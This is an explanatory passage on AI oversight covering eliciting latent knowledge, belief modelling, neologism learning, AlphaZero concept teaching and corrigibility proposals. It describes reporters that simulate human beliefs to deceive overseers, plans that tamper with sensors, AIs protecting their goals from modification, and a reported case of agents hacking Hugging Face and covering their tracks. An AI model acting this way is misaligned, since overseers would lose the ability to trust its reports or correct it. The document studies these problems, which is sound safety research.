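Two years later, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center asked whether people could train an AI to supply the translation itself. They imagined an AI that operates all of a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

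Many of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video. The search may then select a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards.

The proposal is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. They hope it will also answer honestly about scenes they can't judge.

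Training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. In the training scenes people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people occasionally mislabel a scene, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes. Otherwise, the two reporters' answers differ only when a theft leaves no trace that people could detect, and by then the owner is relying on the answer.

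Christiano and colleagues make the analysis precise by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. Real networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal that could fail even under this simple assumption.

### Three proposals for better training data

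The obvious repair is to add scenes that would fool a human observer but for which somebody knows the right answer.

A trusted person could operate the vault herself, try to fool an observer, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer happens to think only of 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer, and training penalises it.

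But training can still produce a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks for all hundred flaws. In training, this reporter goes wrong only when the operator's trick has also fooled the predictor, and the direct translator would go wrong in those cases too. Later the AI finds an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors unknown to humans. Even a perfectly thorough human would miss it, so the reporter reports that the diamond is safe.

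People could first use AI assistants to learn about transistors. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly. They object that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to learn than science. Scientists extend their picture of the world through changes they understand, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever improves the predictions. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"), the two may reach different kinds of understanding with similar computing resources.

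They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which might cost much more to train. They want a method that adds only a little to the cost of an AI, since otherwise people will be under pressure to build the cheaper, unsafe version. On such a budget, humans may never understand as much as the predictor does. The reporter can then learn to simulate the best-informed human possible on that budget, who still doesn't know about the transistors.

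The main argument against trying to explain everything is the time and effort it would take. With enough time, people might well learn all that the AI knows. Christiano and colleagues say only that gradient descent could plausibly learn things that people doing science cannot, and that somebody might yet show otherwise. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude is some evidence for such a gap, since Alpöge was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. The evidence is limited because Claude produced an argument that people can study, whereas a predictor produces only predictions.

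The assistants may also be worse than the argument assumes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

People could also skip the science and adopt whatever model predicts best. In a speculative scheme called imitative generalization, a program learns how a person would predict the video after each possible change to her model of the world, then searches for the change that gives the best predictions. Someone who reasoned with the resulting model could understand the transistor attack and label it correctly.

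The model that predicts best may contain nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". A person using it could then predict every frame of the video and be unable to say whether anyone had stolen anything. Christiano and colleagues compare her position to ours if aliens who were simulating our universe handed us the code. Discovering the universe's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but we might find ourselves in the code within a few years, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. But nobody has a few years to spend on each new AI, and Christiano and colleagues can't yet say how people would recognise the right match in general.

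"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also proposes penalising the human simulator directly during training, for example for being complicated. That works while the AI's model is small. But the human simulator only has to contain a model of a human, which stays the same size, while translation may become more complicated as the AI's model grows, so the simulator may eventually be the simpler of the two.

Penalising slow answers has a different flaw. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can say "safe" at that point, without working out whether the theft happens.

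### Deciding what is relevant

An explanation can include every relevant fact only if somebody can tell which facts are relevant. The overseer can't, because she doesn't know the facts yet. The AI could if it had a good model of what she cares about, but if it has learned to win her approval, it may leave out the facts that would make her disapprove.

Dominance removes the need to choose what to explain by requiring the AI to explain everything relevant to the decision, so the argument about the resources that explanations require is strongest against it. Christiano and colleagues ask for much less, which they call narrow elicitation. The AI doesn't have to teach the overseer any new concepts, because it must give right answers only to questions that already mean something to her and that anyone who understood the situation would answer the same way.

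The reservoir engineers could ask, "Will the dam be as strong in ten years as it is today?" They can ask this without a word for X or a theory of seepage. They do have to think of the question, but there are far fewer things they want to protect than ways those things could be harmed. With a dozen standing questions about the dam, the town and the water supply, they would probably have caught the problem with the spring plan.

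The overseer can also ask why things look normal. Suppose a camera shows a man going about his day. The usual reason is that he is alive and well and the camera works, but somebody might have pointed the camera at a film of him or hired an actor. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish the usual reason from all the others. Its answer doesn't have to describe what happened instead, which might involve technology the overseer has never heard of.

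They accept that an AI that meets this standard will leave things out. In one example, Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain tipped him towards it. The reporter may attribute his choice to chance, since a human has no better account of why people pick one number over another. But if a machine has replaced Bob's memory and makes him say "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he learned it at school.

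The number 7 is harmless, but the same allowance covers subtle manipulation. Someone might watch a ten-second advertisement chosen for her by a brilliant manipulator and decide five years later to devote her life to making paperclips. She could not have noticed anything wrong at any point, and narrow elicitation would not have warned her. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing her future with those in which she watched a different advertisement she would have been equally happy to see. In nearly all of them she has no interest in paperclips, so the AI shouldn't treat her enthusiasm as a reason to help. They say much more work is needed to find out whether the idea is viable.

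Their case for settling for narrow answers is that people who stay safe can leave the harder questions to their future selves, who will understand more. That is reasonable when someone can revisit the decision. But narrow answers don't meet the standard D(H + E) = D(H + M), under which the overseer decides as she would if she understood everything the AI knows. They fall short whenever she has no words for the fact that would have changed her mind. They are enough in the reservoir case because the process that nobody has named ends in a weakened dam, which everyone understands.

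### Convenient translations

A reporter could also make its answers true by changing what the words refer to. If "the diamond is on the pedestal" means "the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal", then a human simulator's answers are almost never false.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise account of what the right translation is, or even of why there should be one. Their rough answer is that the AI's model and the human's model both predict well because parts of each correspond to real things, and the right translation connects the parts that correspond to the same thing.

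They test this on a mistaken concept. Suppose the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If the overseers ask whether there was miasma, the AI should say yes, because "miasma" is their word for whatever makes people at the same gathering fall ill together. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say no, even if the overseers would have inferred miasma from the symptoms.

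Christiano and colleagues don't count cases like miasma as tests of a method, because they are borderline. To show that an AI knew better than it said, they look for a question with two very different answers, about something real whose effects people roughly understand. The AI must be able to predict how people use the words, and something in its computation must track the real thing and improve its performance by doing so. The case of a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away meets these conditions, and no sensible reading of "the diamond is on the pedestal" makes the sentence true. They set aside cases where it is less clear what to say, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

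Commenters raised a similar objection to *Towards formalizing universality*. One argued that nobody can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how it is irrational, so what the agent believes depends on the interpretation. Christiano replied that he doesn't assume there is a fact about what a system believes. The overseer's beliefs have to be at least as good as those that any reasonable interpretation would attribute to the system. Adding arbitrary interpretations doesn't make this harder, because a computation's beliefs are hard to match only when it has done work that makes them accurate.

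So an AI can't get around the requirement by picking a convenient reading, since the overseer has to match all the reasonable ones. Much depends on the word "reasonable", which Christiano calls the biggest source of informality in his definition. Suppose a program simulates a room atom by atom, and Alice and Bob are in the room. Christiano assumes that the program has beliefs about Alice, so the overseer has to find her among the atoms. His reply also works only as a definition, because it doesn't give someone who has just trained a reporter a way to test which translation the reporter has learned.

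### Work since 2021

In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for proposals. One strategy that received an honourable mention in its *ELK prize results* considers two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. A reporter that simulates a human watching the video must give the same answers in both worlds, so training could reward reporters whose answers depend on what actually happened. But this wouldn't guarantee honesty, because a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with an irrelevant hidden detail, such as the voltage on a wire.

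The Alignment Research Center's agenda has since changed a good deal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of it, gives a central place to the "Matching Sampling Principle". Roughly, this holds that analysing a network's structure should give as accurate an estimate of its average output as spending the same amount of computation on running it with random inputs. The hoped-for method begins by monitoring training and detecting structure as it enters the model. This could weaken the argument that learning what a model knows takes too much work. People could pick up each piece as it went in, instead of rediscovering through science what gradient descent had already found, provided that monitoring took little more computation than the training itself. So far the account describes progress on technical problems and a clearer idea of the goal, but nothing an overseer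 could use to question an AI.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training a system to answer overseers' questions about a model, such as whether it has an objective it wouldn't admit to, or whether it treats users differently once it infers who they are. Experimenters can check some of these answers, for example by giving the model the same request from two different users and comparing what it does. The owner of the vault has no such check if the AI has found a way to fool every sensor she could install.

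## The view that an explanation must fit or extend the overseer's concepts

Suppose the reservoir AI accurately writes down everything it knows about the spring plan, including the erosion, but only in terms of X and other quantities the engineers have no names for. The engineers read the account and approve the plan because they can't tell that any of it is about the dam wearing away.

People who put fit first would say that the AI hasn't explained anything yet, because an explanation exists only once somebody has understood it. The standard D(H + E) = D(H + M) supports this view, because E stands for what the overseer learns from the explanation. A true sentence that she can't understand adds nothing to E, so it can't change her decision.

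People also learn little from complete descriptions, such as the printout of every number in the reservoir AI's network. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map isn't enough to understand how the system works. Describing a neural network in finer detail, down to the atoms in the computer chip, would make it even harder to understand.

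The objection that an explanation nobody has understood is still an explanation, just as an unread proof is still a proof, is partly a dispute about words. Whatever we call it, an overseer has to decide with what she has understood by the deadline. A more serious objection is that people can understand a false explanation, as the engineers did when they blamed the plan on the June forecast. So fit can't be the only requirement. Its supporters can claim at most that truth and coverage don't help an overseer without it.

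If the AI has a concept that the overseer lacks, the explanation can translate it into ideas she already has or teach it to her.

### What "flood risk" leaves out

An AI's concepts can often be translated into the overseer's. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network by regression. An overseer can ask about concepts like these in ordinary words.

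X has no such counterpart. Suppose it runs from 0 to 10, floods follow values above 9, and erosion follows several weeks between 4 and 6. The engineers' closest term is "flood risk", which looks like a good translation in the records because high X nearly always came before a flood. With this translation, the spring plan becomes "hold flood risk at a moderate level until June".

The engineers want to be careful, so they add a rule that the gates must open whenever flood risk passes 7 and stay open until it falls to 5. This changes nothing in spring, because the plan never takes X as high as 7. In a wet autumn, the AI used to respond to heavy rain by draining the reservoir until X was down to 2. Now it stops draining at 5 and X stays there for weeks, so the dam loses soil in autumn as well.

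The translation was accurate for high values of X but left out what is special about middle values. People assume that a moderate risk is safer than a high one and nearly as good as a low one. This assumption is reasonable for flood risk but false for X, and the engineers relied on it when they wrote their rule.

A longer translation would have prevented this, such as "a quantity that warns of floods when it is high, and of seepage when it stays in the middle for weeks". Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, given enough of them, but object that long descriptions are hard to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". But here the short translation did more damage than a long, clumsy one would have. Whoever writes the long one also has to know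 that the seepage matters, which is the problem of coverage again.

### Allowing for what the overseer believes

A developer could try to correct for the overseer's misunderstandings instead of improving her understanding. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with a well-known failure in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes gave the hand a good score when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. If the developer knows that an evaluator believed this, her good score is still evidence that she likes grasping, so the developer can reward grasping from then on.

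To make this precise, Lang and Forré describe whatever the AI did, ξ, by a list λ(ξ) of how strongly each feature is present, where the features are the things the overseer cares about. She sees an observation o and comes to believe in a list ε(o), which may be wrong. Let R be how much she values each feature. Then

true value of what happened = λ(ξ) · R

score she gives = ε(o) · R

where the dot means multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding up the results. R is the same in both lines. A developer who knows ε can therefore work back from her scores to R, and then apply R to what really happened.

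This works if the belief model is "complete", which means that any two sets of values that would produce the same scores also agree about the true value of everything the AI could do. It is enough for every possible λ(ξ) to be a weighted sum of the lists ε(o). To meet this condition, the overseer must believe she has seen the relevant features in enough different combinations to cover whatever can happen, but she doesn't have to be right about each case.

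In one of their examples, an evaluator scores computer code for security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She misses a hole in one piece of code and, as far as she knows, has never scored code with a hole. Her scores therefore don't show whether she likes or dislikes holes, and a developer could end up training the AI to write them. Suppose she then notices a hole in another piece of code and gives it −3. She gave 2 to the code with the hidden hole, which otherwise looked the same to her. A hole must then be worth −5 to her, so the developer can lower the mistaken score from 2 to −3 without her ever finding the hidden hole.

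The same method could help at the reservoir if the engineers had scored a plan they knew would weaken the dam. Their low score would show how much they care about the foundation, and a developer could apply that preference to the spring plan without teaching anyone about X. But the developer would need to know which plans weaken the dam. The basic theory takes λ and ε as given, so somebody still has to find out what the AI's actions do and which of them the overseer misjudges.

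Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of a person's features. They show that a richer model can stand in for the true one if a linear translation turns its features into hers, both for what happened and for what she believes happened. If the richer model is also complete, the developer can infer her values without knowing her concepts. They suggest building it from the internals of a large AI model, because other researchers have had some success translating such internals linearly into features people recognise. They have not yet tested this proposal experimentally.

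The method also can't show what the overseer would think of something that none of her own features capture. If X mattered for a reason unrelated to floods, water or the strength of the dam, she would have to learn that reason before her scores could reflect it.

### Neologisms

Hewitt and colleagues want people to learn such things by coining new words (neologisms) for machine concepts. They consider the objection that the gap will close by itself, because AI systems have come to write poems and code much as people do. They reply that systems may become more like us as they approach human ability, but will probably have more concepts we lack once they exceed it. This is a guess, though the chess results below give it some support.

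They caution that naming a concept doesn't amount to understanding it. People can use a name to refer to something, and combine that name with other words, while they are still finding out what the thing is. But people can learn a concept only if it is already within their reach. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described this range as what a learner can do with help but not alone.

In an early experiment, researchers trained a word to stand for what the language model Gemma considered a good answer. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused, saying the recipe might be hazardous. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores. A person who knew only the ordinary word "good" might have expected a bad recipe.

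Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The team added a new word and trained only its list. Each training example had a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. It also had two responses, one with the desired quality, such as flattery, and the model's usual response. Training adjusted the new word's numbers so that the model favoured the response with that quality.

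Researchers trained words for seven qualities, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. On average, the words moved it 92% of the way, but the word for long answers moved it only 36%.

Then they asked the model what each word meant. It had seen no definitions, but it often gave a recognisable description, such as "a digital shrug" for the answers produced by the "wrong answer" word. To check these descriptions, the team put them into the request in place of the word and tested whether the model behaved the same way. Long descriptions, which a second model compiled from the answers to twelve questions, moved the first model 83% of the way to the behaviour the word produced. The first synonym the model offered moved it only 25% of the way.

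This test measures whether a description works on a model, but an overseer needs a description that she can understand and use herself. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. When the team asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The synonym also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker would not guess that "lack" means "brief". The long description of the "wrong answer" word also did very well, at 127%, but it describes random words, truncated sentences and misspellings. Someone who relied on it might watch for gibberish and miss a fluent answer with the wrong date. A better test for oversight would give people the description and check whether they can predict which answers the word produces.

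The team had chosen the qualities themselves, so they already knew what most of these words meant. The word closest to an alien concept was one for answers that Gemini would score as more probable than its usual ones, a quality people have no intuition for. Asking with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the model got five examples instead. Being able to ask for the quality didn't by itself tell people what it consists of.

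The reservoir engineers could try something similar by giving X a name and putting it on a dial. They could then write a rule that works all year: X may stay between 4 and 6 for no more than ten days in a row. But they would first have to learn about the erosion, which the dial doesn't show.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts using only examples. The grandmasters learned these concepts without having words for them.

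AlphaZero looks ahead through many possible continuations and plays the one it rates best. The team assumed that a concept often lies behind this preference, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. They searched for the simplest v that scores the preferred continuation at least as high as a rejected one at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

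Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and the rejected continuation. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so making it small forces most of them to zero. When a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. To find advanced concepts, the team used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Most of the resulting directions were useless or familiar, so the team filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they collected positions that exemplified it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions, tested it on the others, and checked whether it learned more than it would have from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

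To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and then from patterns in human games, using 17,184 positions of each kind. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer copy. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published scores are anonymous.

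| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the diagonal, where Black would want to chase it off with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and be better off, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it, and two of four new ones afterwards.

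Schut and colleagues described the concept, roughly, as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals. That description fits many good chess moves, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. In this case, the examples taught more than a translation into words could have.

Four players are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level look for strange moves anyway. The scores could also understate what the players learned. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another.

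The filters matter more for oversight than for teaching chess, because an overseer has to deal with whichever concepts the AI uses and can't pick only the teachable ones. The study didn't try to teach people any of the concepts that the filters had removed.

Playing better moves is also different from correcting the machine. The study marked an answer as right when it matched AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who noticed that AlphaZero had blundered would have lost a point. If the reservoir engineers learned about X this way, they would get full marks for holding it at 5 from March to June. To test whether the lessons help with correction, researchers could plant a fault in AlphaZero, such as overvaluing its knights, and see whether players who had taken the lessons found more of the resulting mistakes than players who hadn't. Schut and colleagues suggest a step in this direction, letting players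 try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds. Players could then learn why it rejects a plan, as well as which plan it prefers.

### Simplifying an AI's proof

In 2026, specialists took apart and rebuilt an AI's work on two textbook problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard methods take about n³ steps. Decades of research had barely improved on either. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports that Claude found an algorithm that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

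Claude also verified the main results in Lean, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams still worked to understand the algorithm, then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Both problems come down to calculating selected entries in a very large table, where each entry is a sum of products. Earlier methods calculated the selected entries one at a time or filled in the whole table. Claude's algorithm adapts a fast 1982 method for filling in the whole table, skipping the steps needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had once tried a similar approach with other formulas and failed, so they were unusually well prepared to understand why this one works.

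Later in October, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, reduced the central idea to a short rule. In a table where each entry is a sum of two products, calculating an entry directly takes two multiplications. Under their rule, an entry is the sum of six products from a common pool, minus one product of its own. Each product in the pool is used in k entries, so filling the table takes 1 + 6/k multiplications per entry. With k = 81, the smallest value their main theorem allows, that is about 1.07 instead of 2. To handle longer sums, the algorithm applies the rule repeatedly to smaller blocks and calculates only what the selected entries require.

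The simpler argument gives a weaker result. Even in the smallest nontrivial case, the theorem applies only to tables with at least 2⁴⁸⁶ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The corresponding theorem in the original paper needs about 262,000 rows. This is also a kind of translation loss, but a harmless one, because readers get a warning that the engineers who read "flood risk" did not. Karingula and Lovett say that their exponents are weaker, and they state exactly when the theorem applies.

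In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) replaced the central part altogether. Its method for whole numbers uses simple tricks of adding and subtracting overlapping counts, makes some random choices, and takes about five pages to explain.

This is better evidence of understanding than the chess scores. Someone who can replace part of an algorithm and predict what will happen to the rest knows roughly what an overseer would need to know to change an AI's concept. But these specialists started with most of the ideas they needed. The central formula in Claude's algorithm dates from 1981, and Claude used it in a new way. A large group of AI agents also helped Karingula and Lovett look for simplifications.

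The papers also explain the algorithm rather than the AI that found it. A proof can show why the 1981 formula works where others had failed. It doesn't show what led Claude to try that formula, which a developer would need to know to change how Claude looks for algorithms.

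## The view that correction can work without understanding

The reservoir engineers can switch off the gate controller, or order it to keep the water two metres lower, without knowing anything about X. Some people therefore think an overseer needs little explanation if the AI accepts her corrections or she can stop it even when it resists. A client rarely follows every step of her accountant's reasoning, and she doesn't have to if the accountant is on her side and stops when she says so.

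### An AI that wants to be corrected

Paul Christiano, who did much to develop the case for coverage, also wrote an influential argument for relying on the AI's willingness. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if it not only respects an off switch but also helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain in control of it.

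Christiano expects this from an AI that acts on what its overseer wants in the short term. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost all AI systems would protect their goals from modification. Christiano replies that this AI would be an exception, because the overseer also has preferences about whether it protects its goals. When she presses the off button, it turns off because that is what she wants.

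The AI wouldn't need to know its overseer very well. Even a crude model of a person is enough to predict that she wants the AI to stop when she presses the button and doesn't want it to lie to her. Christiano adds that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing such a plan. So an AI clever enough to deceive its overseer should be able to predict that she would object.

Christiano argues that a corrigible AI would try to give its successors a more accurate version of its overseer's preferences. He concludes that corrigibility is a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that many starting points lead to an acceptable result, so developers only have to get close enough. He compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam, where any slip means a fall.

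A reader's comment on *Corrigibility* proposes an AI that does what people would want if they knew everything relevant that the AI knows. This is close to the standard D(H + E) = D(H + M), except that the AI works out the informed decision itself, so E can be empty. The reservoir AI would predict that engineers who knew about the erosion would reject the spring plan, so it would lower the water in April without teaching anyone about X.

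The view is strongest when the AI acts on what its overseers would decide if they were informed, since it could then make the right decision even when they couldn't understand any explanation. But it has to predict their decision correctly. Suppose that lowering the water behind a dam in April would protect the foundation but leave farms without irrigation in August. Some informed engineers would accept that, and others would look for a compromise. If the AI guesses wrong, the engineers may never find out, because it didn't ask them to choose.

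Christiano acknowledges gaps in his argument. Some small errors would still stop an AI from being corrigible, though he hopes developers can make those errors unlikely. An AI that cooperates only because it shares the overseer's long-term values could become her adversary if their values differed slightly. And an AI that learned corrigibility in training may not be corrigible in situations unlike its training.

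Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then reinterpret corrigibility in an extreme way once it was more capable. Christiano answered that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, so the AI wouldn't treat it as a principle to reconsider. Nobody can settle this by argument alone, and an AI that had drifted too far from corrigibility to return to it would have no reason to tell its overseer.

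### Corrigibility as the only goal

Alignment researcher Max Harms doubts that corrigibility will emerge when developers train an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In 2024 he proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal, in place of human values or a mixture such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Almost any other useful goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself from changes. An AI that is nearly corrigible should help its developers make it more corrigible.

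Harms thinks a single simple property underlies obedience, caution, low impact, transparency and willingness to accept shutdown or modification. An AI with this property should therefore be open with its principal, the person it serves, about what it is doing. So his proposal still calls for explanations, but it gives the AI a reason to provide them.

Harms's basin also works differently from Christiano's, in which AI systems design better successors. Harms relies on developers to improve the AI through slow, careful training, including examples chosen to expose its faults. The developers would have to recognise those faults, and alien concepts make that difficult.

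He thinks training might make an AI less corrigible over time, because corrigibility may conflict with the way capable agents naturally develop, but he isn't sure it would. He says his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically failed badly. He also warns that a corrigible AI would be very easy to misuse, since it would serve a malicious principal too.

### A brake for any AI

Engineers may prefer a safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI's good will. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), sets the problem of alignment aside. He would treat an AI model like any powerful insider in a company, who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. The limits on what the model can reach and do should be outside the model, and an authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down in the middle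 of a task.

A month earlier, Microsoft AI had published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the draft requires the models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They may not set their own goals, extend their own access, or carry on after their authorisation expires. The businesses and people who use the models can't override these requirements.

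Microsoft has not trained its current models on the code, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027. Microsoft describes the code as a "north star" and not a guarantee, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, and accepts that keeping control may mean giving up some capability or autonomy.

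Both Nadella and the draft code still call for a good deal of explanation. The code forbids models to hide records of their actions from human auditors. It also rules out communication that people can't readily understand, both in a model's written reasoning and between AI systems, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave readable, tamper-proof evidence, so that people can reconstruct how an outcome came about without relying on the model's own account. Nadella argues that companies should insist on seeing a model's reasoning but shouldn't depend on it, because nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful.

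At the reservoir, a perfect record of this kind might show that on 14 April the AI lowered gate 2 to an opening of 30 centimetres and the water rose by 4 centimetres. The engineers could read every entry from March to June and know exactly what the AI had done, but they wouldn't learn how this was affecting the foundation. The ban on obscure communication wouldn't help either. A network can compute X in its activations without X appearing in its messages, just as the river-flow network tracked soil moisture without anyone training it to.

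### Approving only what one understands

An overseer who can stop the AI could also refuse to approve any plan unless she understands why it would work. The AI then couldn't act on knowledge she lacks without first explaining it to her. In a discussion of informed oversight, someone suggested a version of this rule to Christiano, in which the overseer gives a low score to any action she can't follow and catches up later with the help of AI assistants.

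Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the results are good. But the AI may know about a flaw that the results don't show, so she is still judging by appearances. If she keeps refusing such plans, she permanently gives up a large range of things the AI could do.

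By the time assistants can explain the accelerator, the AI may be proposing more sophisticated plans that they can't explain. Christiano also expects developers who wait to fall behind less careful competitors. The rule is easier to defend when refusing does little harm. A dam operator might lose some water by rejecting every strange plan, and that could be worth accepting to avoid losing the dam.

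The rule is also hard to state. Christiano points out that any action has many consequences we understand and many we don't, and that we can't rule out the ones we haven't thought of. The rule stops plans that look strange, but the spring plan looks ordinary despite having a strange consequence. The engineers would say they understood the plan, and they would approve it.

The same questioner suggested a looser test, in which the overseer asks how much she would approve of the plan if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes miss bad side effects, but people also miss them when they make their own decisions. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search, and such a search brings back the problem of plans that only look good. Another participant noted that an AI with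 harmful aims could search for a harmful plan that also has a normal explanation and submit the two together, which would pass the strict rule as well.

Few people could follow the strict rule. We often do things because similar things have worked before, and Christiano considers this reasoning too important to give up. This reasoning can go wrong even when no AI is involved. In the questioner's example, someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries various defences. One of them happens to make the detector show "no attack" during an attack, so the defence seems to work and the person uses it more and more.

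### What stopping leaves undecided

The view is most plausible for the simplest kind of correction, which is stopping the AI. The overseer needs only an alarm to do that, and she can find out later what set it off. But the spring plan sets off no alarm, because the water is at the planned level and every gauge reading looks normal.

An AI may also try to avoid detection. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents at times tried to cover their tracks when they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. A stop button would have helped only if someone had noticed the attack.

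Stopping also leaves a job half done. InfoCom describes one of Microsoft's test scenarios, in which a model has to stop transferring files without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. That is sensible, because undoing the work would be another action nobody had asked for. But somebody then has to decide what to do with the files, and they need to know which ones have moved to do that.

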